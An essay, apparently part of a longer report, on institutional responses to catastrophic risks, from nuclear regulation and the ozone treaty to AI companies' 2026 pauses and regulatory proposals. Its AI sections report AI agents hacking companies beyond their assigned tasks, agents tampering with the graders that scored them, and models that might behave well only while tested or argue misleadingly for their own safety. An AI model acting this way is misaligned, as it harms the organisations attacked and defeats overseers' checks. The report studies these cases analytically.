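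Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. When it reported in July 2012, its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The commission found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity. Years earlier, another government safety body had decided that plants need not prepare for a long power cut, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

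According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, the commission described the faults of everyone involved but blamed Japanese culture rather than any single organisation. Blaming a culture comes close to Beck's organised irresponsibility, since nobody can dismiss or sue it. Culture is also an inadequate explanation, because the United States had made much the same mistake with offshore oil.

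The commission wanted an "essential transformation process" in regulation before Japan continued with nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced the old agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. Reactors had to meet stricter standards before restarting, and the first restarted in August 2015. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The authority still faces political pressure. When the government decided to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, one of the authority's five commissioners voted against the accompanying safety rules.

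In 1982 the US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil escaped for 87 days. A month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary ordered that the agency be broken up. By October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, revenue and safety.

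A presidential commission found that the inspectors had lacked the training and resources to keep up with deep-water drilling, and separation alone could not make them competent. The government tightened the rules on preventing blowouts in 2016, relaxed them in 2019 and restored some of them in 2023.

Congress had ended this kind of double mandate for nuclear power only eight years before the Interior Department set one up for offshore oil. The United States did not apply the lesson it had learned from reactors to drilling until after a drilling disaster. This is evidence against the hope that small accidents in one field will prepare institutions for a catastrophe in another.

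### Reform before the worst happened

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission before any major accident at an American commercial reactor. Its motives were mixed. Critics had complained for years about the commission's conflict of interest, but after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon also wanted an agency that could license new plants faster. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island five years later.

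The reform was also incomplete, because Congress corrected the conflict of interest for private industry but mostly left it in place where the government was the producer. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw commercial reactors but got almost no power over the government's own nuclear laboratories and weapons plants. Those passed to what became the Department of Energy, which *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) describes as still regulating itself. The department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes, let millions of gallons of waste reach groundwater and injected unwitting people with plutonium. In the 1990s a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force recommended outside regulation to remove the "inherent conflict of interest", but the effort stalled.

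The ozone layer is a more impressive case. Rowland and Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, their largest maker, promised to stop production if the science showed CFCs were a health hazard, but it disputed the evidence and lobbied against regulation. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used CFCs. When new rules looked unlikely around 1980, DuPont wound down its research on substitutes.

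In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. DuPont and other American CFC producers supported international limits the following year. They expected tighter American rules, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. After further evidence of ozone loss in 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and governments soon agreed to phase them out.

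The treaty also dealt with countries that might otherwise have left the effort to others. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost part of its market. From the early 1990s, richer members paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and United Nations scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Many of the substitutes for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

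Governments prevented only part of the ozone loss, because much ozone had already gone by the time they agreed to act. But the loss was gradual, and people could measure it while there was still time to stop it.

### Weapons that states gave up

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. His advisers thought these weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal, and that American research might help poorer states acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The public was hostile too, partly because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial.

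A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, but it included no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

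This case is close to the test proposed earlier for whether a danger comes from a particular producer or from rivalry. One producer stopped and its rival did more, which fits Schmachtenberger's account better than Kemp's. It supports that account only weakly, though, because the Soviet programme was decades old and might have grown anyway. The United States removed one source of accidents and theft by ending its programme, but we can't tell whether this lowered the total danger.

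Nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and much larger cuts followed as the Cold War ended. Baum put the total at about 17,000 in 2014. It is now about 12,000, more than 80% below the peak.

The danger has probably fallen by less than the number of weapons. Baum writes that a war with hundreds or thousands of weapons could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to threaten billions of people with famine, so the states could give up most of their remaining weapons and still be able to cause a catastrophe. Having fewer weapons reduces the chances of accident or theft, but whether a war starts depends more on relations between governments.

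Governments have not secured the reduction either. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The two countries had built up these checks over decades but lost them within a few years as relations worsened.

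### Whether a producer can judge the danger in advance

Most of these reformers had evidence from an accident, a measurement or a long record of complaints. Sometimes people must judge a danger before anything like it has happened, and those who understand it best are usually the ones who want to go ahead with the activity that creates it.

In 1945, the makers of the atomic bomb considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put his limit for going ahead at three chances in a million, and said the calculated risk had come out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the scientists' report that could have produced such a figure. When Kent made inquiries, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made it up. Bethe thought the real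 risk was negligible. Even so, Compton, a leading scientist, seems to have believed that he and a few colleagues could accept a small but real risk for everyone on Earth.

NASA produced detailed risk figures for Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried 72 pounds of plutonium. In August 1999 Cassini was due to fly within about 500 miles of Earth to gain speed. If it had burned up in the atmosphere, the plutonium would have spread around the world. NASA put the chance of that at less than one in a million. Its analysts considered small meteoroids hitting a fuel tank, and they put the chance of software errors at 3 in a trillion and of errors in navigational design at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later, NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. Johnson observes that NASA had treated this kind of failure as practically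 impossible for Cassini.

The most instructive case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists there planned to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang. In 1999 a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, a *strangelet*, which is a hypothetical speck of matter containing many strange quarks, a kind of particle absent from ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story.

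The laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report. According to Johnson, the judge Richard Posner later pointed out that all four either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted its results for their own theoretical work. One of them, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the director was in a difficult position because ignoring an "absurd" safety question would have damaged the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel made people think there must be a problem.

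The panel reported in September 1999 that a disaster was "firmly excluded". In the revised version of the report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that a disaster could happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to matter, these lumps are negatively charged, and collisions of this kind can create them. There are theoretical reasons to doubt each condition, especially the last two. Searches at two lower-energy accelerators, which Jaffe and colleagues thought more likely than RHIC to make strangelets, had also failed to find any, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

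Their second argument was that the Moon has survived similar collisions. Nuclei from space have been hitting its surface for billions of years, sometimes as hard as the nuclei in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. On the panel's most cautious assumptions in 1999, the Moon had been through about 10,000 times as many relevant collisions as the collider would produce in its planned ten years.

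Kent showed that the Moon's survival proves little about the collider's safety, although it sounds very reassuring. If the expected number of dangerous strangelets from the collider is n, the expected number on the Moon so far is about 10,000n, and the Moon's chance of having survived is e^(−10,000n).

| Dangerous strangelets expected at the collider (n) | Expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
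|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival rules out a high chance of disaster at the collider. But it isn't clear evidence against a chance of 1 in 10,000, because the Moon could easily have survived a risk that small. The panel described this bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guessed that they had looked only at the top row of the table.

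Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had derived a much tighter bound from the rate at which stars explode. They put the risk below 1 in 500 million a year and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million would add up to a 63% chance of disaster over that time. CERN was planning a similar experiment, so its physicists also had a stake in the result.

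The two groups also weakened each other's evidence. The CERN physicists described a kind of strangelet that only collisions between gold nuclei could produce, in which case the Moon's survival would be irrelevant. The Brookhaven panel replied that if strangelets decayed quickly, those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, but one made on Earth might still have time to do damage.

Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then six billion, to get expected deaths. The CERN bound allowed for 120 over ten years, and the Brookhaven panel's revised bound, ten times tighter than its first, allowed for 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The head of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd". Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for radioactive waste, under which the risk of killing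 roughly five people must not exceed one in a million per year. To meet the same standard, a risk to everyone alive would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 per year, even ignoring future generations.

Kent himself stressed that a bound is not an estimate. The true risk may well have been zero, and he did not dispute the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues said in their revised report that they relied mainly on those arguments, and that anyone willing to assume sufficiently strange physics could defeat any bound. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the safety case depend on the physicists' confidence in their own theory. If one safety argument in 10,000 contains an error serious enough to make it worthless, no argument of this kind can by itself establish a risk as low as 1 in 10^15, even if its calculation gives a smaller number. Kent's standard may be right in principle but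 impossible for any laboratory to meet.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, under which an experiment would be acceptable if it was less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. This standard resembles Jablonowski's natural background level. Kent objected that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die naturally.

Kent's main proposal was that people should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone had an experiment to defend, and do the research well in advance, with experts who had no stake in the outcome. He also thought that a cautious programme of smaller experiments could have reduced the uncertainty at Brookhaven. Experts with no stake may be hard to find in a narrow field. Kent himself criticised CERN's physicists even though CERN had financially supported his work on the subject, so it may be enough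 that an assessor's career doesn't depend on the answer.

Outside critics improved the analysis but could not make the laboratory reconsider its decision. After hearing from Kent, the Brookhaven panel corrected its paper, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. But as far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought fresh approval based on the revised case, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original report. Two lawsuits led to no real review of the risk, partly because American law makes it hard to sue the government over harm that has not yet happened. Johnson thinks courts should provide such a review.

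The collider ran for about 25 years without destroying anything. This says little about whether the panel had reasoned well, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. (The slowest version of the disaster could also take longer than that to become noticeable.)

### The warning that looks false

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people must believe a catastrophe is possible in order to prevent it, but that if they succeed, it will still seem impossible and their effort will look wasted. He thinks people can know that a disaster is coming without really believing it, and that this disbelief is a bigger obstacle to action than scientific uncertainty. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a great war had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

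Logically, the paradox is fairly easy to resolve. A warning usually says what will happen if people do nothing, so it can be true even if they act and nothing happens. Suppose we gave a warning a 50% chance of being true, and thought that if it was true, prevention would work nine times in ten. After a decade without disaster, we should still give the warning a 47% chance of having been true. Such a decade is nearly as likely whether the warning was true or not, so it is only weak evidence of a false alarm.

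Dupuy accepts that this is how prevention works on the ordinary view of time, but he doubts that a merely possible disaster can move people. His alternative, "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the future as fixed and the catastrophe as part of it. But if fear always led people to prevent the catastrophe, it would not be part of the future. Dupuy therefore wants an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people block the catastrophe, "barring an accident". The accident is the catastrophe itself, which would happen in the very unlikely event that deterrence failed. Since that probability is never zero, the catastrophe remains part of the future, and Dupuy thinks this is what makes the deterrence work. The metaphysics is hard to accept and perhaps unnecessary, since a government could get much the same effect by publishing a realistic estimate of the chance that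 its precautions will fail.

People can also simulate the disaster that was avoided. In 2009 a group led by NASA scientists modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Scientists could check the models against the ozone loss that had already occurred, so few people now claim that the Montreal Protocol solved an imaginary problem. No such check is possible for a danger that gives no partial signs. If the Brookhaven panel had recommended cancelling the collider, nobody could have shown that the panel was right, and the physicists who lost their experiment would have had good reason to complain.

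A regulator with a long record of preventing accidents looks expensive and unnecessary, so its success may lead legislators to cut its budget or loosen its rules.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample. People write histories of the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but they are less likely to notice a danger that institutions ignored and that happened not to cause a disaster.

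Even a random sample of six would be too small to show that institutions reliably succeed. If they succeeded 61% of the time, they would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. Even a 95% success rate might not be enough, because a society that faced ten separate catastrophic dangers would have a 40% chance of failing at least once.

The absence of past extinctions is poor evidence that institutions are good at preventing them, because any civilisation able to check its records has survived. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a danger with a 90% chance of destroying them, about 100 would survive, and their historians would find no past extinction. If the chance were only 1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would find none either. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because they leave survivors, but only if a society handles large dangers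 in roughly the way it handles small ones. One reason to doubt that it does is Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an extinction.

### What the early reforms had in common

The people who acted early gave up fairly little. Congress left the nuclear industry in business when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. CFCs made up only a few per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company expected to sell the replacements. Nixon abandoned weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless while keeping thousands of nuclear ones. Having a substitute made the decision much easier, though Nixon's substitute was itself a catastrophic danger.

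Most of the world's CFCs also came from a small number of chemical companies, so governments knew whom to regulate and could check whether production was falling. Only a few states had large biological weapons programmes, but laboratories are easier to hide than chemical sales, and the Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades.

Measurable harm contributed most to reform in the case of ozone. Scientists could report ozone loss each spring, which gave governments something to respond to before a catastrophe. The AI incidents of 2026 may serve as similar warnings. Measurable harm played a much smaller part in the decision on biological weapons, so it can't have been essential to every early reform.

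With so few cases, we can't tell which of these conditions mattered most, or whether luck and individual leaders mattered more. Climate change suggests that being able to measure a harm isn't enough when many people cause it and stopping is costly. Its harm is measurable, and governments signed a treaty on it only five years after the Montreal Protocol. But billions of people burn fossil fuels, and for decades the substitutes were expensive. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

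Dupuy cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If this is right, a substitute makes people readier to believe the warning as well as making it easier to act. DuPont's behaviour suggests that governments can push companies to develop substitutes by credibly threatening regulation. The company cut back its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again. The prospect of a substitute also made stricter limits easier to adopt.

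## AI companies as the source of a danger and of its remedy

The leading AI companies are unusual among the producers of a danger because their own chief executives warn the public about it. DuPont, by contrast, disputed the evidence against CFCs for years. Some of the AI companies also claim that their work makes the danger smaller than it would otherwise be.

### The case for careful builders

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice. Since many companies can build powerful AI, he believes a careful company can reduce the risk from all of them.

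Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the industry. Anthropic also tries to use recruitment to put pressure on other companies. When people join because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

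But Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first race does not make up for the second if even the best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to please their new employer, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

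Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined chance of 27%. A more careful company then joins them, with a 2% chance of its own. If it doesn't affect the others, the total rises to 29%. If its example lowers each of their chances to 8%, the total falls to 24%, but if competing with it makes them rush and raises each chance to 12%, the total rises to 33%. The newcomer only has to lower each of the others' chances to about 9.4% to offset its own 2%.

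So the newcomer's influence on its rivals matters more than its own caution, unless it displaces a careless company. Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without Anthropic, but there is some evidence that it pushes rivals toward both caution and speed. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. But Anthropic also acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, which speeds up its work. That gives its rivals more reason to do the same.

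### A pledge that did not last

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

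The reasoning is coherent, since a company that stops alone may simply let a less careful one overtake it. But every company can reason this way. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It could make that offer without expecting to have to act on it. As with Ostrom's irrigator, the hard part would be keeping the promise once doing so went against its interests.

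### Restraint after accidents

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

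Other companies had similar accidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

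OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work.

| 2026 | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Halted outside hacking tests, and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Claude's attacks on three organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Agents that evaded internet restrictions or probed government websites |
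| September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Paused the general release of new frontier models | Weaknesses in detecting misuse |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Three of the six steps responded to a particular incident, and all six came after the attack on Hugging Face. Institutions usually learn from accidents, and that worked here because the accidents were mild. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, the July attack was an unusually useful warning, since it showed on a small scale how a much larger disaster might happen. But other dangerous faults in AI could first appear in a system capable of serious harm.

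Companies also seem to learn more from their own accidents than from each other's. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have taken precautions, but its releases show that a pause at two companies does not stop the others.

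Outsiders played a large part in exposing these accidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role, and Google made its disclosure after a journalist asked questions. Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records, but only after the news from OpenAI prompted the search.

A pause in releasing models also reduces the danger less than a pause in training them. If a company keeps a new model from the public, customers cannot misuse it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought in September that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow.

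### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's training delay is better evidence for self-restraint. The company put off the first and largest stage of training from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

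Nine months earlier, the same company had weakened its written policy by dropping its promise to pause. It later acted more cautiously than that policy required. Neither the policy nor the company's conduct seems a reliable guide to what it will do next, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The delay probably slowed the whole field by less than six weeks. If a rival is two weeks behind, it can take the lead after two weeks and advance the frontier itself. In that case, most of the benefit comes from making Anthropic's own next model safer, which is still worthwhile.

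Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it now has shareholders who could object to costly delays. But its shares jumped on news of the six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), even as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. Investors may have expected something worse, or may think that a serious accident would cost more than the delay. One day's trading doesn't show which explanation is right, but restraint does not always conflict with a company's financial interest.

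NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company in that position may overestimate how careless its rivals are, and then take more risks than it would if the companies could see one another's work.

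### Pacing the frontier

Some of the pressure for a general slowdown came from employees of AI companies, who published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei linked to it in his September essay when he took up the same goal. Employees can be a useful check because they see problems before regulators do and a company can't easily replace its best researchers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

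The first step has gone furthest. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have had much the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They can check whether a company follows its own rules during training, which outsiders can't see. But thezvi finds that the companies have not given the full access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators only verify and report, so someone else would have to stop a company that ignored them.

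On 30 November, Amodei added five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its training as well as its release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor, and forbid companies from passing certain capability levels without matching gains in safety.

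The waiting period addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait slows a company less than it seems to, because the old model keeps working in the meantime. If the new model makes research m times as fast and the wait lasts w days, the next model arrives later by

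w × (1 − 1/m)

provided that the remaining research would take the old model longer than the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs seven days and a 90-day wait costs 45. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, they cost about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore restrains a company more as self-improvement becomes more powerful, which is what Amodei wants from a measure that he compares to a control rod in a reactor. Even so, 14 days is tiny beside the nine-month lag that a group called the AI Futures Project gives as an example.

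Willison (2026) quotes a harsher test from the programmer Jeremy Howard. Howard argues that if the company with the best model stopped using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, the frontier by definition could not advance. This isn't quite right, since a rival could use the model to build a better one and become the new leader. Howard opposes slowing down, but he objects that Anthropic keeps for itself the use of AI it describes as most dangerous. A two-week wait would address only a small part of that objection.

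### Agreement between companies or law

OpenAI offered a different plan on the day Amodei published his principles. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

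OpenAI proposes to set these limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code, and that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

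Amodei would leave those questions to the law because he thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Amodei's proposals go further than the accord, for example by covering models that companies use only internally.

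States have moved faster than Congress, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses the auditing of AI companies. A legal requirement covers companies that would never volunteer for an audit, but an audit is only as good as the standard it applies. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy the letter of such a law with a report that gives officials little information. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed it.

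The obstacles are mostly political. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The November elections gave Democrats a majority in the new Congress, but Trump can still veto a bill. In China, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep Washington dominant. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not on a joint limit on the speed of AI development. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, also opposed the September proposal.

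Some opponents distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Regulators can be captured or abuse their power, but Amodei's plan divides the work among agencies, licensed testers, evaluators and courts. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they became very capable.

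Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi points out that the concern about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping unilaterally. Amodei has not said clearly whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included China and every other serious competitor. His answer would show how much of his position depends on rivalry.

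Some people also suspect that the warnings are good for business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* mentions sceptics who see them as a way to attract regulation while Anthropic keeps racing. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, who don't sell AI models, think Anthropic has understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

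### AI as the repairer of AI

Companies want time for safety research, and they increasingly expect AI to do that research. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Parekh reports that its models found a large share of them. AI is well suited to this job because a person can test whether a reported weakness is real and whether the repair works. But the figure doesn't show how much danger remains. For example, if the search caught 90% of the problems, about 2,000 remain.

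The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI for AI Safety* (2025) that people will probably need AI's help to make AI safe. AI already speeds up the development of more capable AI, and safety research would fall further behind if it continued at human speed. He therefore wants a second feedback loop, in which AI that people can trust helps them make the next generation trustworthy. AI could also help people estimate risks and verify agreements to slow down.

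Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet able to overpower the people using it. Slowing capability research would lengthen this period and give automated safety research more time. But much of the time gained by a pause would be wasted if there were little useful research to do.

Safety work that keeps pace with AI capabilities may not be enough if it starts out behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. If both grow equally fast, the gap stays the same, but it may already be unsafe. If people start with a large margin of control, the gap could widen for a while without disaster. Claims that safety is catching up are hard to check because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two.

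The main objection to automated safety research, which Carlsmith takes seriously in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), is that unreliable systems would be judging the work. An AI might produce a convincing but mistaken argument that a new model is safe, and human researchers might not notice the mistake. A model with aims of its own might produce such an argument on purpose. Safety research needs both experiments and arguments about how a much stronger system will behave, and the arguments are harder to check.

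Using one AI to review another helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 research results, of which 100 are wrong, and an independent reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so ten get through. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the first AI that cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, 55 get through. Adding a second independent reviewer would reduce the ten to one, but adding a second copy would reduce the 55 only to about 50.

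People can measure part of this problem by planting errors, as in Rahman's scheme for testing inspectors. This works best for detecting reviewers who are honest but incompetent. A model that recognised the test could behave well until it ended, and the July agents had tried to tamper with the system that graded them. Their attempt makes a good score from an AI weaker evidence that its work is sound, though it doesn't show that all AI reviewers are untrustworthy.

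In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and two colleagues found that language models tended to score their own writing higher than other texts that human readers considered equally good. If Claude similarly overrates its own research, the true share could be lower.

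People could check the figure fairly easily by rating 400 randomly chosen pieces of work, which would let them estimate the share to within about four percentage points either way. They would still have to agree on what it means to lead a piece of research, and they might find that Claude led many small tasks but few decisions about what to study. Flattering ratings alone probably can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, though the increase doesn't measure whether the research made AI safer.

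### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

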